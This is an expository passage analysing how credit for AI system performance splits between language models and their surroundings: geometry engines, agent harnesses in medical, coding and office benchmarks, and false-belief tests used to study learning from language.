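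Contributions measured this way needn't add up to the number of problems solved. Removing the models loses 26 of the 42 problems AlphaGeometry2 solved. Removing the engine would lose all 42, because the models couldn't write a complete proof without it, so the two losses add up to 68.

Conversely, a small drop in the score doesn't show that the removed part did nothing. AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solve 27 problems, and removing Wu's method only lowers that to 25, although Wu's method can solve 15 by itself, because AlphaGeometry can also solve 13 of those 15. The same applies to removing the interpreter when the model could do long multiplication in text instead.

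The engine isn't necessary for olympiad geometry either. GPT-4 solved none of the 30 problems when it had to write the proofs itself, and in early 2025 Chervonyi and colleagues expected tools to stay essential until models became faster and stopped hallucinating. A few months later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes both as working in natural language from start to finish. Both models solved that year's geometry problem without a geometry engine, and HAGeo solved it in under 20 seconds without a language model, so neither part was necessary for that problem, though each would be very hard to remove from a system built around it.

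General models have since improved further. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42 on the full 2026 olympiad, not just its geometry problems. Four other systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, also got perfect scores in a separate test.

Specialist geometry systems have mostly kept both the language model and the engine, and given the model more to do. AlphaGeometry's model only added points to the diagram. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that also proposes intermediate claims for the engine to check, over as many as 200 steps. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 44 of 50 problems, compared with AlphaGeometry2's 42 on the same set. It did significantly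 worse when it could only add points.

*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plans the proof and algebra software looks for identities like $c\,g=y\,h$ above. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, then verifies every step. The system also translates the problems, and it proved 29 of 43 past IMO problems from its own translations. For the other 14, it found counterexamples showing that its translations were false as written. It proved all 14 after an expert corrected them, so stating the problem correctly was apparently the hardest part to do without people.

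### Battleship with the language model called last

Geometry may be a special case because its engine is unusually good. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, tried a similar experiment on an agent that plays a version of Battleship. The agent has 40 shots to find ships covering 14 squares of an 8×8 board. It can also ask up to 15 questions, and some of the information it receives is wrong.

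The agent's work was moved into ordinary code one layer at a time. The first layer, belief, keeps 500 possible arrangements of the ships and fires at the square most likely to hold one. Planning simulates possible shots and questions and chooses the one that should narrow down the arrangements most. Reflection tracks the accuracy of the agent's predictions and switches to preset tactics if it stays poor. Only the last layer, revision, uses a language model, the small gemma4:e4b, which can propose a change of tactics when accuracy stays poor.

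Each version played 54 games. For comparison, Jung and Son also had language models play without any of these layers.

| Version | Turns that used a language model | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Belief only | 0% | 50.0% |
| Belief and planning | 0% | 74.1% |
| Reflection layer installed but switched off | 0% | 57.4% |
| Reflection layer switched on | 0% | 55.6% |
| Revision by a language model | 4.3% | 53.7% |
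| GPT-5 nano alone | 100% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 100% | 77.8% |

Jung and Son had decided in advance to credit the "heavy lifting" to whichever layer raised the win rate most. Planning raised it most, adding 24.1 percentage points without a language model. The 95% confidence intervals before and after adding planning overlap slightly (37.1 to 62.9 and 61.1 to 83.9), although Jung and Son write that this was the only step where the intervals don't overlap. The improvement is probably still real, because a standard test comparing 27 wins with 40 gives a p-value of about 0.01. But that test treats the games as independent, and they were played on only 18 different boards.

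The evidence about the language model is much weaker. Adding it changed the number of wins from 30 to 29. In a smaller set of 18 games, the version with the language model had won 61.1%, compared with 50.0% without it, so the direction of the effect isn't consistent.

The harness was also already doing worse than the best one before the model was added. With the reflection layer installed but switched off, the win rate fell from 74.1% to 57.4%, because that version followed different rules for asking questions and asked about eight per game instead of twelve. Jung and Son acknowledge this confound, and also warn that they used one small model and that calculating probabilities works particularly well in Battleship.

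Jung and Son describe the language model's role as what is left after the code has done its part. That depends on the order in which they added the parts. They added the model last, and it could act only when several conditions held at once, including repeated poor predictions and a simulation in which changing tactics would help. GPT-5 mini, which came first and had nothing else to rely on, won slightly more games than the planner. If they had started with GPT-5 mini and then added the planner, the planner might have had little left to do.

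## The same model in different harnesses: medical and coding agents

In Jung and Son's Battleship experiment, the credit each part received depended on the order in which they added the parts. An experimenter can avoid this problem by running every model in every harness and analysing all the scores together. Several groups did this in 2026. Their estimates of how much the harness matters range from almost nothing to nearly everything, partly because they calculated different quantities.

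### Splitting a table of scores

Suppose that model A scores 50 in one harness and 70 in another, while model B scores 60 in both.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 55 | 65 | 60 |

The standard method writes each score as a sum. If $y_{mhr}$ is the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $r$, then

$$y_{mhr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mhr}.$$

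Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, which is 60. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average score minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is the harness's average score minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the combination's average score minus $\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h$. The last term is run-to-run variation, which is a single run's score minus the combination's average. It is zero here because each combination has only one run.

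Both models average 60, so both model effects are zero. The harness effects are −5 and +5. For model A in harness 1, the predicted score is therefore 60 + 0 − 5 = 55, but it scored 50, so the interaction is −5. The other three interactions are also +5 or −5.

To compare the effects, we square them and add them up over the four scores. The harness and the interaction each contribute 4 × 25 = 100, which is half of the variation, and the model contributes nothing.

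The choice of model matters even though the model effects are zero. Model B is ten points better in harness 1 and model A is ten points better in harness 2, so their advantages cancel out.

### Five models in five harnesses

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) split the scores of medical agents this way. They ran five open-weight models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in five harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes and ZeroClaw. Each combination attempted the same 107 tasks three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. All the models ran on the same local setup, with an hour per task. Each harness kept its own prompts, retry rules and nearly all its other settings, so the "harness effect" combines the effects of all of these.

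The tasks were of four kinds. Agents had to choose and calculate clinical risk scores, find one fact in a history of 70 to 100 consultations, work through large sets of clinical data (for example, to find every trial a patient was eligible for), or use a browser to deal with matters such as a refused insurance claim. These are the shares of the variation in scores, in per cent:

| Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run |
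|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Finding a fact | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Clinical data | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Browser | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

On average, the model accounts for well over half of the variation. Roughly a quarter comes from the harness and the interaction together.

Some of that quarter is probably noise. Each combination's average comes from only three runs, so luck makes the combinations look more different than they are. On the clinical-data tasks, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run variation alone would produce an apparent interaction of about 13%, and the measured figure is 14.1%. Subtracting the expected noise throughout leaves about 17% for the harness and the interaction together, and half of that comes from the fact-finding tasks.

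No harness was best for every model. On clinical calculation, for example, Hermes came first with three of the models, Claude Code with one and Codex with one. Most of these leads were small. Only two of the 20 pairings of a model with a kind of task had a winner whose lead was clearly more than chance, and in both the winner was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

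The harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent gave an answer. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculation, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced an answer that could be scored. When Wang and colleagues looked only at the questions that every harness had answered, scores differed by no more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 in eight of ten comparisons. These questions may well be the easy ones, so this comparison probably understates the differences. Still, it suggests that the harness effect on these two kinds of task came more from whether the agent finished than from how good its answers were.

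### Switching off one mechanism at a time

Harnesses differ in many ways at once, so comparing whole harnesses can't show which difference matters. Wang and colleagues therefore built their own, MH-Lab, with three mechanisms that they could switch off separately:

- When the input fills up, the harness has the model summarise the older history.
- The model keeps a written plan, which the harness displays at every turn.
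- The harness lists all the tools directly. With this switched off, the model has to search for a tool and then call it through a special command.

They tested two models. On the browser tasks, the scores changed as follows:

| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Without summaries | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| Without the plan | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Without the direct list of tools | 0.00 | −0.15 |

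Both models needed the summaries. Without them, the history exceeded the input limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 runs. Only GPT-OSS needed the plan. Without it, the model stopped much sooner, after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5. GPT-OSS's three losses add up to 0.50, more than its original score of 0.18, so the contributions can't simply be added together, as was also true in olympiad geometry. The GPT-OSS figures leave out some runs that failed for technical reasons, but counting those as failures changes the figures only slightly.

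Hiding the tools caused a failure that depended on both the model and the harness. The models usually found the right tool by searching, but then called it by its own name instead of through the special command, so the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 attempts at clinical calculation, which used three times as many tokens for the same score. Either a model that followed the instructions or a harness that accepted direct calls would have avoided the problem.

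These results depend on the input limit. Wang and colleagues set it to about 65,000 tokens because, at the models' much larger normal limits, the harnesses they had compared earlier wrote summaries in only 2 to 5% of runs. Switching off a mechanism that acts in a share $p$ of runs can change the average score by at most $p$, so an ablation at the normal limits would have found almost no effect, even if summaries were essential in the runs that used them.

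Wang and colleagues also changed single settings in the existing harnesses. Hermes normally doesn't show a model its browser tools until the model searches for them. Showing the tools from the start raised Qwen's score from 0.17 to 0.50 on 12 browser tasks. The same change led GPT-OSS to use the browser in all 24 attempts instead of three, but it still completed none. Another setting reminds the model to save its answer to a file. With Qwen in ZeroClaw, the reminder raised the fact-finding score from 0.42 to 0.51, because Qwen had often found the right answer without saving it. With GPT-OSS in Hermes, the reminder led to four more saved answers, but all four were wrong.

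### Is the harness the controller?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, from May 2026, gives a general reason to expect the harness to have large effects. It describes an agent as a closed loop, in which the result of each action affects the next. The agent's state includes its whole history and any stored memory, and the harness updates this state after every action. The model receives only the context that the harness selects from the state, and it retains nothing between steps except what the harness puts back into that context.

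The paper concludes that the harness is the loop's controller and that reliability over a long task depends on the harness. It names three quantities that matter:

- Stability is whether the agent, on average, avoids drifting further from its goal.
- Context drift is how fast useful information disappears from the context.
- Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting an error and the model receiving a correction.

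According to the paper, none of these is a property of the model, and no better model can make up for missing feedback.

The last point is right in the sense that a model can't respond to an error message it never receives. But the paper's own definition of stability contradicts the claim that stability belongs to the harness. If $V(s_t)$ is the distance from the goal, an agent is stable when

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t]\le V(s_t).$$

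The average on the left covers all the actions the model might produce, so it changes when the model changes.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a case where error feedback didn't help a model enough. In a harness called Goose, the model Qwen3.8-27B called nonexistent tools 69 times, nearly always one named "read" or "read_file". Even when it recovered from the error, it sometimes didn't finish the work. Other models in Goose used the command line to read the same files. The response to an error depends on the model as well as the harness.

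Calling the harness "the controller" is also partly a choice of words, since an engineer could use that name for the model, which chooses the actions. The loop is a good reason to study the two together, and it fits what Clark and Chalmers meant by a coupled system. But we can't tell from the loop whether changing the harness or the model would alter the score more.

### Harness variance in two senses

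The paper's main claim is that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, scores often vary at least as much with the harness as with the model.

Its first evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness. On a smaller set of programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored nearly 48 points higher in one harness than in another. These differences are large but hard to interpret, because the harnesses came from different teams with different budgets and differed in many ways. A collection of striking cases also doesn't show how large the difference between harnesses typically is.

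The paper therefore adds a controlled experiment with three models, three harnesses and 100 programming tasks. The minimal harness kept the whole history and never retried after an error. The improved one shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls. The full one also checked the model's work at each step and could go back to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

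| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. According to the paper, harness variance was 7.8 times model variance.

However, it uses "harness variance" in two senses. In its general formula, this is the variance of the harness effects $\beta_h$, and the interaction is separate. In its results, the term means the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, averaged over the models, which includes the interaction. In the example with models A and B, the first sense gives 25. The second gives 50, the average of A's variance of 100 and B's variance of 0. "Model variance" is likewise 0 in the first sense and 25 in the second.

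Wang and colleagues prove that including the interaction never changes which variance is larger, because it adds the same amount to both. But it does change the ratio between them. For the nine scores above, the ratio is 7.8 with the interaction and about 30 without it, so anyone who quotes the ratio has to say whether it includes the interaction.

Both ratios also depend on the experimental setup. The three models were chosen because they had almost identical coding scores on a leaderboard, so model variance was likely to be small. The harnesses were designed to differ, and one, a minimal harness, lacked features that most products have. Without it, the ratio of 7.8 falls to about 3.3. The paper reasonably restricts its claim to comparable models, but it notes that harnesses also affect the leaderboard used to judge comparability.

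The paper also reports six ranking reversals out of a possible nine. Three of them depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one task across two runs of 100 tasks each. The reversal between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 is more convincing, since GPT-5.4 led by 2.5 points in the minimal harness and trailed by 2 in the full one.

### From a quarter to 0.3 per cent

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, seem to contradict all this. After repairing many faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, they ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the 642 tasks that remained. They report that the task explained 32% of the variance, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

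| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The 0.3% and Wang and colleagues' quarter are shares of different things, so they can't be compared. Dan and colleagues divided up the variance in the outcomes of 5,778 single attempts, each of which either solved its task or failed. Most of that variance comes from differences in task difficulty and from variation between attempts that no model or harness effect explains. Wang and colleagues averaged each run over its tasks before dividing up the variance, which removes the differences between tasks and most of the luck.

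A harness can have a large effect on success rates and still explain little of the variance in the outcomes of single attempts. Suppose that one harness gives a 50% chance of success on every task and another gives 60%. Most developers would switch to gain those ten percentage points, but the choice of harness would explain only about 1% of the variance.

If we use the nine averages in the table instead, the model accounts for about 80% of the variation, the harness for 9% and the interaction between them for 11%. The harness and the interaction together account for a fifth, close to Wang and colleagues' quarter. The apparent contradiction comes mostly from dividing by different totals.

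The rest of the difference from the 7.8 ratio has ordinary explanations. All three harnesses were working products, and none was stripped down on purpose. The models were less evenly matched, since Inkling was clearly weaker. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also solved about 96% of the tasks, so no harness could have helped them much. Inkling had more room to vary, and on the 51 hardest tasks it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

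One unusual model can greatly change the shares of variation attributed to the model and the harness. Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, such as updating records and preparing reports. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In our analysis of their published averages, the harness and its interaction with the model together account for 49% of the variation with all ten models and 29% without Qwen. The study ran each combination only once, so both figures partly reflect chance.

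A single figure tells us little about how sensitive a model is to its harness, because that sensitivity depends on the tasks and on which harnesses are compared. In the experiment with the minimal, improved and full harnesses, GLM-5.1's score changed by 13 points, more than any other model's. But *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that it was the steadiest of eight models on 67 office tasks involving documents in several languages, scoring between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four harnesses.

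### When the harness mainly changes the cost

In several coding experiments, the harness affected cost or token use more than accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Naman Vats and Oleg Golev, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which found large differences in cost and small ones in accuracy on command-line programming tasks. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern with Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while its accuracy differed by 1.5 points. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task in every harness, so the effect on token use also depends on the model.

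A more expensive harness doesn't always perform better. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot harness cost almost three times as much per task as OpenClaw but met every requirement on only 24.8% of tasks, compared with 31.0% for OpenClaw. Yao and colleagues found that Nanobot called the model 38 times per task, compared with 11 for OpenClaw.

Yao and colleagues also measured how much the interaction matters when choosing a harness. They used some of the tasks to pick the best harness for each model, then compared these choices on the remaining tasks with using one harness for all the models. Testing on separate tasks is a useful check, because an interaction that appeared only by luck in the first set wouldn't help on the second. Choosing a harness for each model raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points, but made almost no difference to the average score, which gives credit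 for partial work.

Accuracy changed much more in a study that used GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that often require searching the web and reading files. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One harness, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Another has it write a complete plan before carrying it out. The third has the same model act as planner, actor and rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in ReAct and 84% in the third harness.

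That 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a technical fault in Anthropic's interface, and counting them as wrong answers halves it. More importantly, ReAct had a web browser where the other harnesses had a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two harnesses had identical tools and helped Opus by similar amounts, so the tools could account for much of the difference that seems to come from planning. Starace acknowledges this problem and treats the comparison between those two harnesses as the one it doesn't affect.

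Among Anthropic's models, Opus, the most capable, gained the most on the harder questions, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness. GPT-5.5, also a leading model, varied by only 6 points. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses, though the share of tasks they completed in full still varied considerably. It seems too early to say that better models will make the harness unimportant.

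Higher accuracy didn't always cost more. On the harder GAIA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first harness was the most accurate combination, at 86%, and the cheapest, at about 23 cents per correct answer. Across the five models, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt and the plan-first harness averaged about 6.

The largest accuracy gaps mostly appear where a harness lacks something the task requires, or where the model can't use its interface. For example, long browser tasks ran out of space without summaries, and Qwen kept trying to call a tool that didn't exist in Goose. When every harness in a comparison provides what the task requires in a form the model can use, the scores tend to be closer and the differences in cost stand out more. The clearest exception is Claude Opus 4.8.

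### Models fitted to a harness

On Li and colleagues' office tasks, Opus 4.8's best score from three runs in each harness was 0.923 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex. Trivedy's account of how companies train these models suggests an explanation. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 while running it in Claude Code, the weights may be fitted to that harness's tools and formats.

This is plausible, but the experiments provide no evidence about how the models were trained, and other results don't fit a simple rule that models do best in their makers' own harnesses. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 did better in Hermes than in OpenAI's own Codex, while GLM-5.2, from a different company, did best in Codex. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did best in Claude Code on all four kinds of medical task. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, Codex came fifth or sixth out of seven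 harnesses for each of the three GPT-5.6 models on general tasks, but first for two of them on tasks with images and other media. However, AgencyBench, a study Yao and colleagues cite, found that proprietary models performed best in their makers' own systems.

Engineers can also tune a harness to suit one model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* mentions a LangChain harness that was tuned around one model and scored lower with a different one.

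Once a model has been trained to work in a particular harness, its score without the harness is no longer a neutral baseline for measuring what the harness adds. Suppose a company starts with a model that scores 60 alone and 70 in the harness. After training in the harness, it scores 50 alone and 80 in the harness. An outsider who removes the harness from the finished product sees a 30-point drop and may conclude that the harness adds 30 points. It added only 10 to the original model. The other 20 come from training, which raised the score with the harness by 10 and lowered the score without it by 10.

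Separating these effects requires testing the weights from before and after training, each with and without the harness. Schick and colleagues could do most of this with Toolformer because they had GPT-J, the model they started from. Training on tool calls slightly improved the model even with the tools disabled, so training a model to use a tool doesn't have to make it worse without the tool. Outsiders can't run this test on Opus 4.8 because Anthropic hasn't released either set of weights.

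The bare model isn't a practical baseline for most agent tasks, because something has to open the files and run the commands. Researchers often use a very simple harness instead, such as mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is a command line. This harness is easy to describe but not neutral, because a command line is unfamiliar to a model that learned to edit files with a special editing tool, but not to one that learned on a command line.

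Running every model in the same harness shows which model does best in that harness. This is what a company needs to know if it has already chosen its software and is looking for a model. But the test doesn't show how the models would compare in other software, since testing only harness 1 would have put model B ahead of model A.

For their main results, Dan and colleagues ran most Claude models in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex and nearly everything else in mini-swe-agent, and called each combination of model and harness a system. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the tasks, and Claude Haiku 5.5 in mini-swe-agent solved 87.2%. This is a fair comparison of two systems that someone could use, but it doesn't show how much of the 12-point gap comes from the models' weights.

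Testing every model in every harness can show whether the models' ranking stays the same when the harness changes, and how large the interaction is among the combinations tested. The smallest useful test has two models and two harnesses, with repeated runs to separate the interaction from chance. Finding out which feature of a harness is responsible takes further experiments that change one feature at a time, as in MH-Lab. Even those experiments may not reveal why a model and a harness work well together, since the scores for Opus 4.8 would be the same whether Anthropic had trained it in Claude Code or the two just happened to suit each other.

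## False-belief tests: what a model's score can say about learning from language

A developer can choose the harness that works best without knowing why it works. But when scientists use language models to test a theory of human learning, as in research on false beliefs, their conclusion depends on what the model learned from and whether anything else helped it.

### Maxi's chocolate

In the early 1980s the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi. He and his mother keep some chocolate in the blue cupboard. While he is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. The psychologists asked the children where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home.

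He will look in the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know the chocolate has moved. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, while 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

One theory is that children learn to reason about false beliefs largely through language. They hear verbs like "know" and "believe", and sentences like "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", which can be true even if Fred stayed at home. Other theories hold that the ability is partly innate, or that it takes social experience as well as words. These explanations are hard to separate by studying children, who normally have language, social experience and a human brain. A model trained only on text has only the language.

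### GPT-3 and the book in the basket

For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote 12 new stories, so that none could have been in the model's training data. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back to read, and the passage ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The next word should be "box". In a matching version, Sean watches Anna move the book, so the next word should be "basket". They also varied the order in which the two places appeared in each passage, which gave 16 versions of each story and 192 passages.

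They gave these to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 called text-davinci-002. For each passage they obtained the probabilities of the two words and calculated

$$\text{log-odds}=\log\frac{p(\text{box})}{p(\text{basket})}.$$

A positive number means the model favours the box. If the model is sensitive to what Sean saw, the log-odds should be higher when he missed the move. This is a weaker requirement than getting the answers right. If the log-odds were always 3 when Sean missed the move and 1 when he saw it, the model would be sensitive to the difference but would choose the box every time and score 50%.

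GPT-3 was sensitive to what the character had seen, and it favoured the right word in 74.5% of the passages. People scored 82.7%, based on 613 of the 1,156 participants. The researchers excluded everyone who failed a question about where the object had been, along with some others. If they had excluded only the answers that named neither place, people would have scored 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. But they had fixed the exclusion rules in advance, and many of the excluded people clearly weren't paying attention, so 82.7% is probably the better estimate.

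Trott and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from GPT-3's log-odds and the wording of the passage. Their predictions improved significantly when they added whether the character saw the move, so GPT-3 hadn't captured everything people were doing.

They therefore concluded only that the statistics of language can produce some sensitivity to false beliefs but can't fully account for people's. They also declined to say whether GPT-3 attributes beliefs to anyone. Researchers have accepted similar evidence that infants and apes do, so one could accept it for GPT-3 too. But if one holds that a text predictor can't reason about minds, its success suggests that the test is flawed.

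### What would follow from a pass

In the essay that proposed the name "LLM-equipped software tool", Trott argued that if a model trained only to predict text behaves as though it tracks beliefs, this supports the view that language alone is enough to learn that behavior. The result doesn't support that view if the system needs something more, such as a separate working memory connected to the model.

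One clean success would be enough to show that a learner can get this behaviour from text. A failure would show much less, since a larger model or one trained on different text might succeed. A success would not show that children learn the same way. GPT-3's training text contained more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

For a success to be clean, four things have to be true:

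- The model learned from ordinary text, without people rating its answers.
- It had no help during the test from a tool, a memory module or a hidden instruction to consider what each character has seen.
- Its training text didn't include the test stories and their answers.
- It got the answers right by keeping track of what the characters know, and not from some cue in the wording.

If a system passes a false-belief test with a memory module connected, we can't tell whether language was enough or the module was necessary. To find out, someone has to remove the module and repeat the test, as with AlphaGeometry's language model.

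Human feedback is harder to classify. When people rate a model's answers, the model learns what they approve of, which is more like social experience than overhearing conversation. If a model needed such ratings to pass false-belief tests, that might support a theory in which children learn about beliefs by being corrected, but it wouldn't support the theory that exposure to language is enough.

Trott and colleagues avoided models trained on human ratings for roughly this reason. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, which may have mattered a great deal. When the models had to produce the next word themselves, text-davinci-002 got 73.4% right and the original GPT-3, which had no instruction training, got 60.4%. More than half of text-davinci-002's margin over 50% was therefore missing from the original GPT-3's score. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the two models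 to establish that instruction training was the only relevant difference.

### The same stories with open models

In 2026 three groups used the same 192 passages to test open-weight models. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models and found that 14 were sensitive to what the character had seen. The best were versions of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, which scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. The average was 56.4%. As before, no model fully accounted for people's answers.

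A score like GPT-3's evidently doesn't require instruction training, a point the GPT-3 study left open. In the new result, the base version of OLMo 2, which hadn't yet had instruction training, was among the best performers. Across the sample, instruction training made no significant difference to accuracy, while each tenfold increase in model size added about eight points.

It is less clear that the models were keeping track of what the characters know. Kouwenhoven and colleagues separated the scores by type of story and by the wording of the last sentence. These are the percentages of correct answers for three sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of its main text training:

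| | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character missed the move, "goes to get" | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| Character missed the move, "thinks" | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| Character saw the move, "goes to get" | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Character saw the move, "thinks" | 69 | 19 | 35 |

When the prompt used the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model was nearly always right if the character had not seen the object moved, and usually wrong if the character had. A program that always chose the original location after "thinks" would score 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

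A sensible explanation is that a model can learn from text that "thinks" often introduces a mistake. "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Bo may not have gone, since a speaker who was sure would normally say "knows". The people in the original study showed the same bias, and Trott and colleagues found that it was about as large as the average across the 41 models. So the statistics of language could account for this human bias, even though they didn't account for the much larger effect of what the character saw.

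The 32-billion model scored 83% in the top row before any instruction training or human feedback, which equals people's overall score on false-belief stories. But its results are not a clean success, because it scored only 35% in the bottom row, where it just had to say that someone who watched the book go into the basket thinks it is in the basket.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) found a stranger mistake in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. In one story, Marta moves some wine from the garage to the fridge while David is out, so she knows where it is. Yet when the last sentence of such a story was about what the mover "thinks", the model favoured the original place. It could usually report where the object was at the start and end, but not who had put it in its original place, which people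 would normally need to know to work out who is mistaken.

Tomer Ullman had found similar weaknesses in GPT-3.5 in 2023, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In the usual story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed that version but failed when Ullman made the bag transparent.

These experiments are good evidence that text alone can teach a model some sensitivity to what a character has seen, but much weaker evidence of a general ability to reason about beliefs. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores don't show the limit of what text can teach.

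### What a closed model leaves unknown

Closed models have done better on such tests, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite studies in which large ones performed as well as older children and adults. Those scores are useful evidence about the products but poor evidence for the theory about language, because parts of the argument depend on details the companies keep secret.

Without access to the training text, nobody outside the company can rule out that it included the test. The 192 passages were new in 2022 but have been public for years, so the risk is greater for later models. Outsiders also can't tell how much text the model needed, which matters for any comparison with children.

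If a company doesn't describe how it trained a model after pretraining, we don't know whether the model learned from text alone. The later training may have included instruction training, human ratings, or even practice on stories about false beliefs.

Hidden instructions and tools undermine the assumption that the model had no help with the test. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the credit assignment problem in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* The components they list include filters, web search, hidden reasoning and the rule that picks a word from the model's probabilities. A model might pass because of its weights, or because of an instruction in the system prompt to reason carefully about each character.

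Everything else is harder to check when the model version is unknown or discontinued. OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-002, so nobody can ask it about Marta now. In March 2023 it also announced the end of Codex, a programming model that nearly a hundred papers had used, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Testing a newer model with a similar name doesn't solve the problem, because its training may have been different.

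The GPT-3 experiment also needed the probabilities of two particular words. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early model, that gives the probability of any word a researcher chooses. A researcher can still ask a chatbot where Sean will look, but this also tests how well the model answers questions, so such questions may favour models with more later training, regardless of what they learned about beliefs from text.

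### Should scientists leave out the best models?

Anna Rogers, a natural language processing researcher, argued in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023) that researchers can't meaningfully study closed models. A baseline is the score that a new method is compared with. Rogers proposed that reviewers shouldn't be able to demand a comparison with any model that isn't open and reasonably reproducible.

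The proposed rule is more modest than the argument behind it, and easier to defend. If a reviewer insists on a comparison with a closed product and the company changes the product a month later, nobody can check whether the new method was better. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main conferences in the field, now tells reviewers not to ask for such comparisons.

One objection is that the most capable systems are closed, so research that ignores them will describe weaker ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", though he warns against treating the gap as a single number. Someone who read only studies of open models might conclude that language models do worse than adults on false-belief tests, when some closed systems apparently don't.

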